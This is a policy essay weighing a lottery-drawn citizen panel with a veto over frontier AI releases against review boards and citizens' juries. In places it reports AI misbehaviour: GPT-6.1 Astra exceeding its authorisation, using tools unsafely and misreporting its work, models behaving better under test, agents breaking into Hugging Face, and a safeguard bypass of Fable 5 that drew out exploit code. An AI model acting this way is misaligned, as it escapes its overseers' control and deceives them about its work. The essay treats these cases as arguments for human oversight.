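Under Frazier's plan, citizens set standards in advance and specialists check the models, which is close to what the panel that investigated the Tuskegee study wanted for medical research. But a constitution only describes how a model should behave. A developer could adopt an excellent one and still produce a model that doesn't follow it, and the Council would have no vote on whether to release that model.

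In 2022, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, proposed a board that would review individual requests from outside researchers for access to a model. Each researcher would submit a proposal of two or three pages, and at least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess it. The board would then recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would make the final decision, but the public would know if it overruled the board.

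The Stanford plan covers only researchers' access and explicitly excludes release to ordinary users. Its most useful idea for a citizen panel is that norms would emerge from a series of decisions, each about a particular model, purpose and kind of access. Liang and colleagues expected the public to distrust a board dominated by developers, but worried that a board without any would lose touch with reality.

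*Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, comes closest to proposing a veto on releases. He wants independent evaluators to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" for every new frontier model, and he would bar any model that fails from public release. Either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government could do the evaluations. He thinks CAISI would have easier access to classified information, but a president could press it to block or clear a model for political reasons. Private auditors would be less exposed to that pressure, but the developers would pay them, much as sponsors pay commercial review boards.

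Sexton points out that two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, would create such auditors without requiring anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Sexton's own plan would require a decision before launch, but it gives citizens no part in that decision.

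### What a veto needs in order to work

A veto is only useful if the people who hold it can get good evidence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse a product based on the results. Drug companies run trials to the FDA's standards because they can't sell the drug otherwise, and the trials give the FDA the evidence it needs to refuse a drug sensibly. Most of the system's cost comes from the trials, not the final decision. By the same reasoning, a citizen panel with a vote but no say over the tests would lack control over the more expensive and more informative part of the process.

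Carpenter and Ezell say drug approval is workable because the regulator can identify the product and the company, see that testing is taking place, and measure the main risks. Liver damage is one of the risks they cite. Researchers have studied it for decades, so the board for the migraine trial knows which blood tests to ask for and what a bad result looks like.

Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can change what an AI model can do by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. There is no well-established list of warning signs for catastrophic harm, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave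 better during a test than in use.

They leave open the possibility of approval. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act let the government remove products from sale but not block new medicines beforehand. That power came decades later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. They acknowledge that waiting for AI tests to mature in the same way is risky because the worst harms might come first.

Testing has improved since they wrote. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared how readily three OpenAI models carried out unauthorised attacks in simulation, and found that the newest, GPT-6 Astra, was the most likely to do so. A panel could use a comparison like that, but still couldn't learn from it how likely a real attack was.

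### What writers on AI make of review boards

Several writers have suggested copying review boards for AI, though usually to review research rather than releases. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) borrows mainly from the biosafety committees that oversee genetic engineering, takes some features from human-subjects boards, and proposes matching the level of review to a project's risk.

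In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) treat institutional review boards as evidence that a veto can restrain a dangerous activity. They think ethics statements do little to prevent military use of AI research because nobody has the authority to refuse it. They want a veto that applies only when a case meets conditions written in advance, and they would give the people most at risk as much power in the decision as the experts.

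They support this with a small mathematical model. If *n* organisations share responsibility for a decision, and each of the others cooperates with probability *α*, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is:

*ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / n*

With their default values of six organisations and a probability of 0.95, *ρ* is about 13 percent. Adding a veto raises it to 100 percent, but only because they set it to 100 percent whenever a veto exists. The equation fairly illustrates how responsibility gets lost in a long chain of organisations, but it is not evidence that a veto works. They also write, without giving data, that review boards have "demonstrably constrained research harms", although no federal agency has measured how well the boards protect people.

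Their list of the boards' limits is more useful. It includes the narrow remit described earlier, uneven quality, and pressure from the institutions that house the boards. A legislature could give a citizen panel a wider remit, but it would find uneven quality and outside pressure harder to prevent, because they depend on money and on who has power over the panel.

Some organisations have set up their own review boards for algorithms. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on 2023 interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science at companies, government agencies, universities and nonprofits. Eight described such a board. Five of these boards could stop a project, while the other three, including the only one in the technology sector, only gave advice. The boards' members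 were mostly specialists in fields such as privacy, medicine, risk and data science, and none of the descriptions mentions a member of the general public.

One interviewee in finance said low-risk approvals could be almost instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. Another, in health care, said full approval could take more than a year. Nobody could say what counted as success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one interviewee suggested that not getting sued would be a good sign.

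None of the 17 people interviewed thought that an ordinary institutional review board was enough for AI. Interviewees pointed out that these boards cover only research, often exempt projects that use existing data, and aren't designed to monitor a system for years after its launch. The sample is small and is weak evidence about frontier developers, but it shows that even in-house boards of specialists struggle to tell whether they are doing any good.

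### Who decides on releases now

In late 2026 a frontier developer makes the first decision about its own model, using thresholds it wrote. The "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework covers models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI still released the model, but it slowed the release to add safety tests, began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and reserved the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

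OpenAI did stop the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint reported that OpenAI was also weighing a trade-off, because it wanted a model that would persist with difficult tasks but wouldn't exceed its instructions to finish them.

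A developer can evidently decide not to release its own product, even when that puts it at some disadvantage. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether the company would have kept to the same standard if a rival had been about to launch something better.

Outside evaluators provide a partial check. Developers can submit models to CAISI before release, but Sexton notes that this is voluntary and they can stop at any time. He also considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

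The US government can intervene too, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. It says its own staff, private testers and the US and British governments had already spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Three days after the release, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. An official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

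The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

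Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the danger. The government could have responded, but Sexton says officials never explained their decision or what had changed to make the model safe. The public therefore can't tell whether the 19 days without Fable 5 prevented an attack or only inconvenienced its users.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Sexton wants much the same. Both are asking for a known procedure with written criteria, which review boards already have.

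Any veto on releases would have come too late to prevent some of the harms of 2026. During a test that year, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks.

### How often would a panel have to decide?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. In 2026 it found that models held the lead on this index for a median of about seven weeks. The time between frontier releases is probably shorter, since some frontier models never take the lead.

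If the lead changed every seven weeks, there would be seven or eight new leaders a year. Including frontier models that never lead, a national panel might receive 15 to 20 applications a year. That is a guess, but even twice as many would be a light workload for a review board. Review time is a harder constraint, because a full-board review at the median academic institution took about 43 days in 2021. At that speed, a typical model would spend most of its seven weeks in the lead waiting to be released.

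### A working design

The hypothetical design below draws on the proposals above and is meant to address the problems in the Astra and Fable cases. A legislature could change any of the numbers.

Congress would create a pool of 100 paid citizens, drawn by lot, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing, as in Frazier's plan. Half would be replaced each year, so some members would always remember earlier cases. For each application, organisers would draw a panel of 25 from the pool. With 20 applications a year, each member would serve on about five panels a year. Drawing a new group from the public for every model would require a three-month briefing each time, which is longer than most models stay in the lead.

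The law would have to specify that the panel reviews a model together with its safeguards and intended users. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but one was released to the public with strong safeguards and the other to a few partners with weaker ones. A panel could reasonably approve one and refuse the other. Small updates would not need a vote unless they weakened the safeguards or made the model much more capable.

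CAISI would produce the main evidence. The developer would hand over its own test results, and CAISI would repeat the important ones and add others. Developers would pay a fee into a common fund but couldn't choose their evaluator, which removes the main worry about auditors who depend on their clients. The panel would get a report of perhaps 30 pages in plain language, covering:

- what the model can do that models already on the market can't;
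- how much effort it took testers to get past the safeguards;
- how often it exceeded its instructions or misreported what it had done;
- what the evaluators disagreed about, and the developer's reply.

The comparison with existing models matters because it was the central issue in the Fable dispute. If a dozen available models can already find the same software flaws, refusing to approve one more does little good.

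Some evidence would have to stay secret, because a detailed description of how to defeat a safeguard is dangerous and some intelligence about attackers is classified. CAISI staff with security clearance would read that material and tell the panel what it implied. The citizens would have to trust the staff's account, although they could ask a second cleared evaluator to check it.

Under the law, the panel would decide only whether the remaining risks are acceptable, including risks to people who will never use the model, given its likely benefits and what is already available. The panel could vote by majority to approve the release, approve it for a limited group first, send the application back once with a specific question, or refuse it. If it refused, it would give written reasons, and the developer could apply again after three months. The next panel would see those reasons.

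The process would take 30 days from a complete application. CAISI would have 20 days to write its report, and the panel would then have 10 days to read it, question the evaluators and the developer, and vote. English committees already complete the combined review of drug trials in a median of 29 days, so the target isn't absurd. But 20 days is very little time to test a frontier model, so CAISI would need access while the developer was still finishing it. After the Fable episode, Anthropic promised the government such early access for models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

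Under this design, if the panel missed its deadline, the developer could release the model only to vetted organisations until the panel voted. Treating a missed deadline as refusal would let a slow panel block a model without giving a reason, while treating it as approval could let a developer benefit from wasting the panel's time.

The panel would never have seen GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI withdrew the model before applying to release it. If the company had applied, the citizens would have had to decide how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in return for a more persistent model. That is partly a question of values, so it is reasonable to ask them. But they would first need to know whether "exceeding its authorisation" meant editing an extra file or logging in to somebody else's server.

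Fable 5 would probably have passed, since Anthropic said that no tester had found a way to unlock a broad range of its cyber capabilities, and the Amazon report prompted the government to act only after the launch. Citizens voting before release can't consider evidence that arrives later. The Commerce Department would keep its power to suspend a model immediately, but would have to give the panel its reasons. The suspension would lapse unless the panel confirmed it within 14 days. Under these rules, Anthropic would at least have learned what it was accused of, and the citizens would have heard both sides.

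### How the panel would differ from a review board

| | US review boards | Citizen panel in this design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | About 2,300 | One pool for the whole country |
| Caseload | Varies; Coast IRB reviewed 356 studies in five years | Perhaps 15 to 20 releases a year |
| Lay members | At least one non-scientist and one outsider, who may be the same person, on a board of five or more | All voting members |
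| Who bears the risk | Mainly the people in the study | Users, and people who never use the model |
| Can they consent? | Usually, by signing a form | Users can partly; others can't |
| Written criteria | A list in the Common Rule | One question in law, with few agreed measures of severe risk |
| Confidential evidence | The protocol, and whatever else the board asks the investigator for | A report for the panel; secret details for cleared evaluators only |
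| Can the decision be reversed? | The board can suspend a study but can't undo an injury | The developer can switch off a hosted model but can't recall published weights |

The largest difference is in the rows on risk and consent. A patient can decline to join the migraine trial, but someone whose hospital loses its records because a criminal used a new model has no such choice, so the panel would accept or refuse the risk for them. The panel would also have no consent form to read, which is what lay members of review boards do most.

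How a developer releases a model determines whether the decision can be reversed. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. Liang and colleagues noted in 2022 that access through a developer's own service can be monitored and revoked. A panel could approve hosted access and watch the effects for three months, but it could not reverse its approval once the weights were published. The law should therefore require a separate vote before a developer publishes weights, probably with a larger majority.

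## Which of the boards' failings would citizen approval of AI releases repeat?

A citizen panel would repeat a failing of the review boards only if it shared the cause. Some causes would be absent, such as having to judge colleagues. Nobody has run such a panel, so the probabilities in this section are rough judgements. They assume the working design described earlier, in which organisers draw 25 citizens from a standing pool of 100 and the panel decides within 30 days.

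### Would two panels make the same decision?

Review boards disagree largely because their standards are vague and each board has its own members and its own memory of past cases. Even a single national panel could be inconsistent, because its members would change with each application and its standard, whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable, is about as vague as the boards' "reasonable". One group of 25 could refuse a model that a different group would have approved.

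Some simple algebra gives an idea of how often. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly drawn panel would approve a particular model. If two panels decide separately, the chance that only the first approves is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that only the second does is the same, so:

*probability of disagreement = 2p(1 − p)*

If four out of five panels would approve a model, two panels will disagree about it 32 percent of the time. A developer whose model was refused could fairly complain of bad luck.

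The value of *p* depends on how divided the citizens are. Suppose that each of the 25 members has the same chance of voting to approve, that they vote independently, and that the majority wins:

| Chance that each member votes to approve | Chance that the panel approves (*p*) | Chance that two panels disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 55 percent | 69 percent | 42 percent |
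| 60 percent | 85 percent | 26 percent |
| 70 percent | 98 percent | 3 percent |

Panels would thus disagree often only about models that split the public fairly evenly. Larger panels would also disagree less often. In the 60 percent case, two nine-member boards would disagree 39 percent of the time, but two groups of 100 only about 5 percent of the time. But real members talk to each other. If a persuasive early speaker sways ten people, the panel behaves like a smaller one, and disagreement is more common than the table shows.

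Researchers have sometimes run citizens' juries in pairs, which gives a partial check on whether separate panels reach the same decision. A citizens' jury is usually a group of 12 to 24 people who hear witnesses for three to five days and then try to agree or vote on a policy question, according to *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?*. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two English juries of 17 people each. Both heard the same five witnesses on whether a health service body should build new research records from patients' files, and both backed the idea, by 17 to 0 and 13 to 4.

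In the closing questionnaires, jurors also said who should have access to the records. The two juries had opposite majorities on two of the seven kinds of user, council staff planning care homes and a private company comparing hospitals' death rates. Ten of the 17 jurors in one jury would have given each of them access, compared with six of 17 in the other. Most people in both juries had opposed access for both users before hearing any evidence, so the same three-day programme changed the majority view in only one jury.

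van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran a similar pair of five-day juries with 18 people each in Manchester and Coventry. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. The two juries voted much alike in three scenarios out of four. In the fourth, which concerned recruitment for jobs, Manchester divided equally among the three systems while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the compromise. Two pairs of juries are too few to estimate a rate of disagreement, but they do show that it can survive identical evidence and the same facilitators.

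Keeping the same people together should make decisions more consistent. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) gave the same online juries similar cases, changing the members' pseudonyms so that they wouldn't realise they had deliberated together before. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the experiment involved 1,403 people and 259 trials, and that groups generally judged parallel cases consistently. This is encouraging for a standing jury, but two panels of 25 drawn from a pool of 100 would share only about six members.

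Written criteria would push *p* towards 0 or 1. Suppose the law required panels to refuse any model that carried out unauthorised attacks in more than 5 percent of simulated runs. Nearly every panel would then refuse a model that did so in 30 percent. If such criteria raised *p* from 0.8 to 0.95 for a typical model, disagreement would fall from 32 percent to 9.5 percent.

Criteria do less to produce agreement when people disagree about values. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* reports that New Zealand jurors who had heard the same arguments became polarised and never reached a consensus. Citizens on an AI panel could agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether faster drug discovery justifies some extra help to criminals.

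Published reasons reduce disagreement by letting a later panel follow an earlier one. If the second panel follows the earlier decision in a fraction *f* of cases and otherwise decides independently, the probability of disagreement is (1 − *f*) × 2*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.8, raising *f* from zero to one half lowers that probability from 32 to 16 percent, but the second panel would also copy the first panel's mistakes.

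Most applications would probably be easy to decide. Suppose 15 of 20 models are clear cases with *p* at 0.97 and five are close ones with *p* at 0.7. A second set of panels would reverse about three of the 20 decisions. The true mix could easily produce fewer reversals, so a safer prediction is at least two in 20, with a probability of about 75 percent.

### Would a panel be as slow as a board?

Boards take weeks mainly because applications arrive incomplete, members meet on a schedule, and busy investigators are slow to answer questions. A national panel could avoid much of this delay because it would have 15 to 20 cases a year, paid members who could meet whenever a report was ready, and applicants with a strong incentive to reply the same day. England's fast track for Covid-19 research had similar advantages and approved urgent studies within days. Testing is harder to speed up, and the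 evaluators would use 20 of the 30 days for it.

In June 2026 a presidential order set up a voluntary 30-day window for national security agencies to examine the most cyber-capable models before release. The order doesn't let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If the panel reviewed a model during the same 30 days, it would add little to the wait for companies that already take part.

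AI companies release models so quickly that even a one-month review seems long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median leader stays on top for seven weeks. A 30-day review would last 61 percent as long as that, and a 60-day review 122 percent. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.4 as released on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, seven weeks later. If OpenAI had submitted each model for a 60-day review on those dates, the panel would still have had 11 days left on GPT-5.4 when it received GPT-5.5.

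However, these percentages overstate what a developer would lose if every company had to wait 30 days. Each model would still lead for just as long, starting a month later. A developer would lose 61 percent of its lead only if its rivals did not go through review.

Users would lose a month of access to better models. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 the following April, a gain of about 1.3 points every 30 days. The uncertainty range around GPT-5.5 Pro's score is about 12 points wide, so many people wouldn't notice a month's gain. The delay might still matter a great deal to someone whose work depended on one new ability.

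Foreign developers are the rivals most likely to escape review. In the same data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scores about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier. With a gap of that size, a delay of one or two months wouldn't put a Chinese model in front, but a six-month backlog might.

Some citizens would welcome the delay. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. If those figures are right, about 17 members of a typical 25-person panel would start out thinking AI was advancing too quickly. Hardly anyone joins a review board hoping to slow the research it reviews. A citizen who wanted more time could vote to send an application back with a question, even if she didn't care about the answer.

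She would probably be disappointed. A review of fixed length delays each release by a month, but releases then arrive at the same rate as before, and developers can keep training and using their next models during the review. To slow AI down for longer, the panel would have to refuse models repeatedly.

The panel would probably vote on most complete applications within 30 days (about 70 percent likely). Delay is a greater risk before an application is accepted as complete, because an office with a legal deadline has a reason to call it incomplete. The boards' published times also leave out much of this earlier stage. The typical developer would probably spend more than 30 days preparing and correcting its application (about 60 percent likely), although it could do some of that work while finishing the model.

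### Who would widen the panel's job?

The boards' work grew because people blamed them for harm in studies they had approved but seldom for good research they had stopped, and because their permanent staff had to satisfy federal auditors. Citizens serving two-year terms would have less to fear, since they have no career in regulation to protect and each shares the decision with 24 others. Refusing an AI model would also upset its developer and waiting customers, who could complain publicly. Citizens would therefore be blamed more evenly for wrong approvals and wrong refusals than review boards are.

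The staff of the panel's office, however, would decide when an application was complete, which updates were big enough to need a vote, and perhaps which models counted as frontier models at all. If they classed an update as minor and a criminal then used it to attack a hospital, Congress would want to question them, while many of the citizens would already have finished their terms. After that, the staff would surely class the next such update as major.

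Unclear boundaries make it easier for officials to extend a rule, because they don't have to defend the change. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article about the Trump administration's framework for frontier models, Conner (2026) pointed out that the government had not published the framework and that nobody outside the government could be sure which models it covered.

Staff can also influence what citizens think about. In *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies of citizens' assemblies and similar bodies and found that expert input affects citizens partly through the choice of agenda and the work of facilitators. An office that prepared every report could pass its own worries on to the panel without casting a vote.

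The boards' demands grew partly through the conditions they attached to approvals. The working design mostly prevents this, because the only condition the panel can attach is limiting a release to a small group first. But the panel publishes its reasons for refusing a model, and while these make decisions more consistent, they would also lengthen applications. If a panel refused a model partly because the developer had no plan for monitoring misuse, every later applicant would include such a plan, even for a model that didn't need one.

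The application file would very probably double in length within five years (about 80 percent). The panel would probably also end up reviewing kinds of model or update that the law originally left out, but this is less certain (about 60 percent) because developers have the money and lawyers to resist.

### How citizens' juries respond to experts

Review boards are deferential for two main reasons. They accept applicants' claims without checking them, even when they could, and their lay members hesitate to challenge the scientists on the board. A panel of only laypeople removes most of that social pressure. A member who doesn't know what a safety filter is can ask without embarrassment, because the other 24 probably don't know either.

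A lone lay member of a review board has colleagues who understand the science. When Coast IRB considered the fake surgical gel, one doctor asked whether the FDA had really approved it. A panel of laypeople might not think to ask the equivalent question about a safety test, so they would depend on outside experts to suggest questions as well as answer them.

Newig found substantial evidence that experts influence what citizens discuss and recommend. This influence was strongest when time was short, the subject was highly technical, or organisers chose experts opaquely or from too narrow a range. Where citizens had plenty of time, competing experts and neutral facilitators, they could reinterpret what they heard and reach their own judgement. An AI panel would work in conditions close to those where expert influence was strongest. It would have ten days to judge a very technical product, and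 would hear about some of the evidence only through officials with security clearance.

A juror who hears a good argument ought to change her mind, but it is hard to tell persuasion from manipulation. In the juries on patient records, 17 of the 34 jurors became more willing to share data and two moved towards giving patients more control. To keep the evidence balanced, the organisers had called one witness who favoured wider use, one who favoured tighter control and an ethicist who argued both ways, and an independent panel had vetted much of the material.

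Even so, most of the changes in jurors' views would have suited the project's sponsors, who included a national institute for research with health data. Jurors might have changed their views in the same way simply because they had learned more. Without a comparison jury that heard other witnesses, nobody can tell whether learning or bias in the testimony explains the changes. Most jurors reported no bias, but one thought the differences in quality between the witnesses' presentations were a deliberate attempt to manipulate the jury.

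In the juries on AI, citizens evidently weighed each case for themselves. The most accurate system gave no explanation, yet 86 percent of jurors chose it for diagnosing strokes and 92 percent for matching donated kidneys. Only 22 percent chose it for a criminal justice decision. The stroke and kidney results contradict a common assumption among experts that the public wants AI systems to explain their decisions.

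However, the organisers had made up the accuracy figures to make the choices clear, and the jurors could take those figures as given. With a real model, the figures themselves might be disputed. These results are good evidence that citizens can judge a trade-off when somebody trustworthy supplies the facts, but not that they can tell when a supplied fact is false.

Pressure from experts can also backfire. *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes a member of a South Australian jury on nuclear waste who thought the organisers had wanted approval from the start, and who wrote that "the more they pushed, the more the jury became suspicious". This is one angry participant's account, so it can't show how common the reaction is. But it suggests that citizens might refuse a safe model because they dislike how it is being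 promoted, an error that worries about deference don't cover.

A better experiment would borrow GAO's method. Researchers could give several juries a safety report containing one important false claim, let half of them question a critical expert, and count how many juries asked for the underlying evidence. None of the jury studies described here planted such an error.

Until someone does that, the panel would probably follow the evaluators' main conclusion in at least nine cases out of ten (about 80 percent likely). That would be sensible if the evaluators were good. If they had missed a false claim in the developer's results, the panel would almost certainly miss it too (about 90 percent likely). The panel's protection against a dishonest developer would therefore come mostly from CAISI's practice of repeating the important tests itself.

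### How much can the boards' record predict?

An opponent of citizen panels could cite the boards' record as evidence against any case-by-case approval. Researchers have documented boards contradicting each other since at least 1982, and sending each study to a single board made the disagreement harder to see but didn't remove its causes. If any group that decides each case afresh will be inconsistent, citizen panels would be too.

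The paired juries support this argument on inconsistency, because they disagreed despite having the same evidence and no scientists to outvote them. The argument is weaker on delay, because English ethics committees also decide case by case and finish the combined review of drug trials in about a month. It fails on deference, because a system of fixed rules can accept claims with just as little scrutiny. HHS registered GAO's fake review board through an online form, without any official having to assess it.

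A citizen panel could still make inconsistent decisions even with more lay members and clearer standards than the boards had. Supporters of a panel could blame the boards' record entirely on those two weaknesses, and they have a point about lay members' silence, since a citizen among 24 others has less reason to feel intimidated than the only layperson on a board of 25. But the two English juries on patient records were entirely lay and had a carefully drafted question, and they still disagreed about access. Clear standards help only if someone checks each requirement, and most of the boards in the ventilator trial approved consent forms that lacked an element listed in the regulations.

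Review boards may also be too unlike a release panel to predict its failings, given the differences in who consents, how rich the applicants are and how many people a refusal affects.

This objection applies mainly to the forecasts of longer applications and a wider remit, which rest mostly on the boards' history. Anyone who finds the comparison weak has reason to lower both, perhaps from 80 to 60 percent for longer applications and from 60 to 40 percent for a wider remit. The predictions that decisions will be inconsistent and that citizens will depend on their evaluators have support from outside the boards. Inconsistency follows from drawing different people, and evidence from juries supports that prediction independently.

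The boards' record is not a useful guide to how often citizens would refuse to approve a model. No board has had an applicant as influential as a large AI developer, and the boards' low refusal rates are hard to interpret.

### Approving each release, setting criteria, or hearing exceptions

Instead of approving every release, citizens could set criteria in advance and leave evaluators to apply them. They could also hear only exceptional cases, such as when evaluators disagree about a model, or when a model fails a criterion but its developer says the benefits justify releasing it.

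No US law requires any of these. Proposals in Congress to require evaluation before release had not become law as of late 2026, according to *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam's summary of the country's rules on frontier AI. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, which resemble the use of fixed criteria but give citizens no role.

Here is how the designs would compare with 20 applications a year, of which five are close cases:

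| | Sign-off on each release | Criteria in advance | Exceptions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that a second panel would reverse | About three | None by citizens, though evaluators may read the criteria differently | About two |
| Total waiting time | 600 days | 400 days | 450 days |
| How the remit could grow | The office widens its definitions | Every incident adds a criterion and nobody removes one | Nervous staff refer more and more cases |
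| Whom citizens depend on | The evaluators who write each report | The experts who draft the options | The staff who choose the cases |
| What citizens can't stop | A danger that the report leaves out | A dangerous model that meets every criterion | A dangerous model that staff don't refer |

The waiting times assume that evaluators need 20 days for each model and citizens need 10 more for each one they vote on. Even if citizens vote on every release, they account for only a third of the delay, so anyone who mainly wants faster decisions should put money into testing.

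Hearing only exceptions would remove few of the reversals, because panels disagree mostly about close cases, which they would still hear. Its main advantage is that it frees members' time, which would allow larger panels. Five cases with all 100 members take the same number of sittings as twenty cases with 25 members each. If 55 percent of citizens would approve a model, two panels of 25 disagree about it 42 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two panels of 100. Members could also spend longer on each case, which should make them less dependent on experts if Newig is right.

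A serious weakness of this design is that the staff would get the blame if they cleared a model that later did harm, so they would be tempted to refer anything doubtful to the citizens. Northwestern University's office did much the same when it sent nearly every social science project to the full board. After a few years, the panel might be voting on almost every release again. A cap on referrals would prevent that, but it could force the office to clear a model it had doubts about.

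The staff might also make the opposite error and fail to refer a case that the citizens would have wanted to hear. Members of the pool could have the right to call in any model if, say, 20 of them asked. Citizens could also review one or two randomly chosen models a year that the evaluators had already cleared, to check what the staff were letting through.

Setting criteria in advance gives citizens the best conditions for independent judgement. They could take months, hear experts who disagreed, and publish a draft for others to criticise. But the team behind the juries on patient records spent nine months designing and refining the question for a three-day sitting. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change five or six times in that period. Criteria would therefore have to describe the harm that citizens want to avoid, such as attacks that no user asked for, and leave the choice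 of tests to the evaluators, who could update them for each new model.

A more general objection applies to any panel with a veto. *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* summarises the philosopher Cristina Lafont's argument that if small groups of citizens made binding decisions, everyone else would have to defer blindly to a majority of people who aren't like them. She thinks this is worse when members change their minds during the process, because they no longer think as the public does. She would limit such groups to giving advice and encouraging public debate.

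Her argument is strongest against sign-off on each release. In ten days the members would have learned things that the rest of the country had not, and some of the evidence would be secret, so the published reasons for a refusal might omit the fact on which it was based. The public can debate draft criteria before they affect anyone, and Congress could vote on them. Hearings on exceptions would raise the same problem with secret evidence, but there would be only a few each year.
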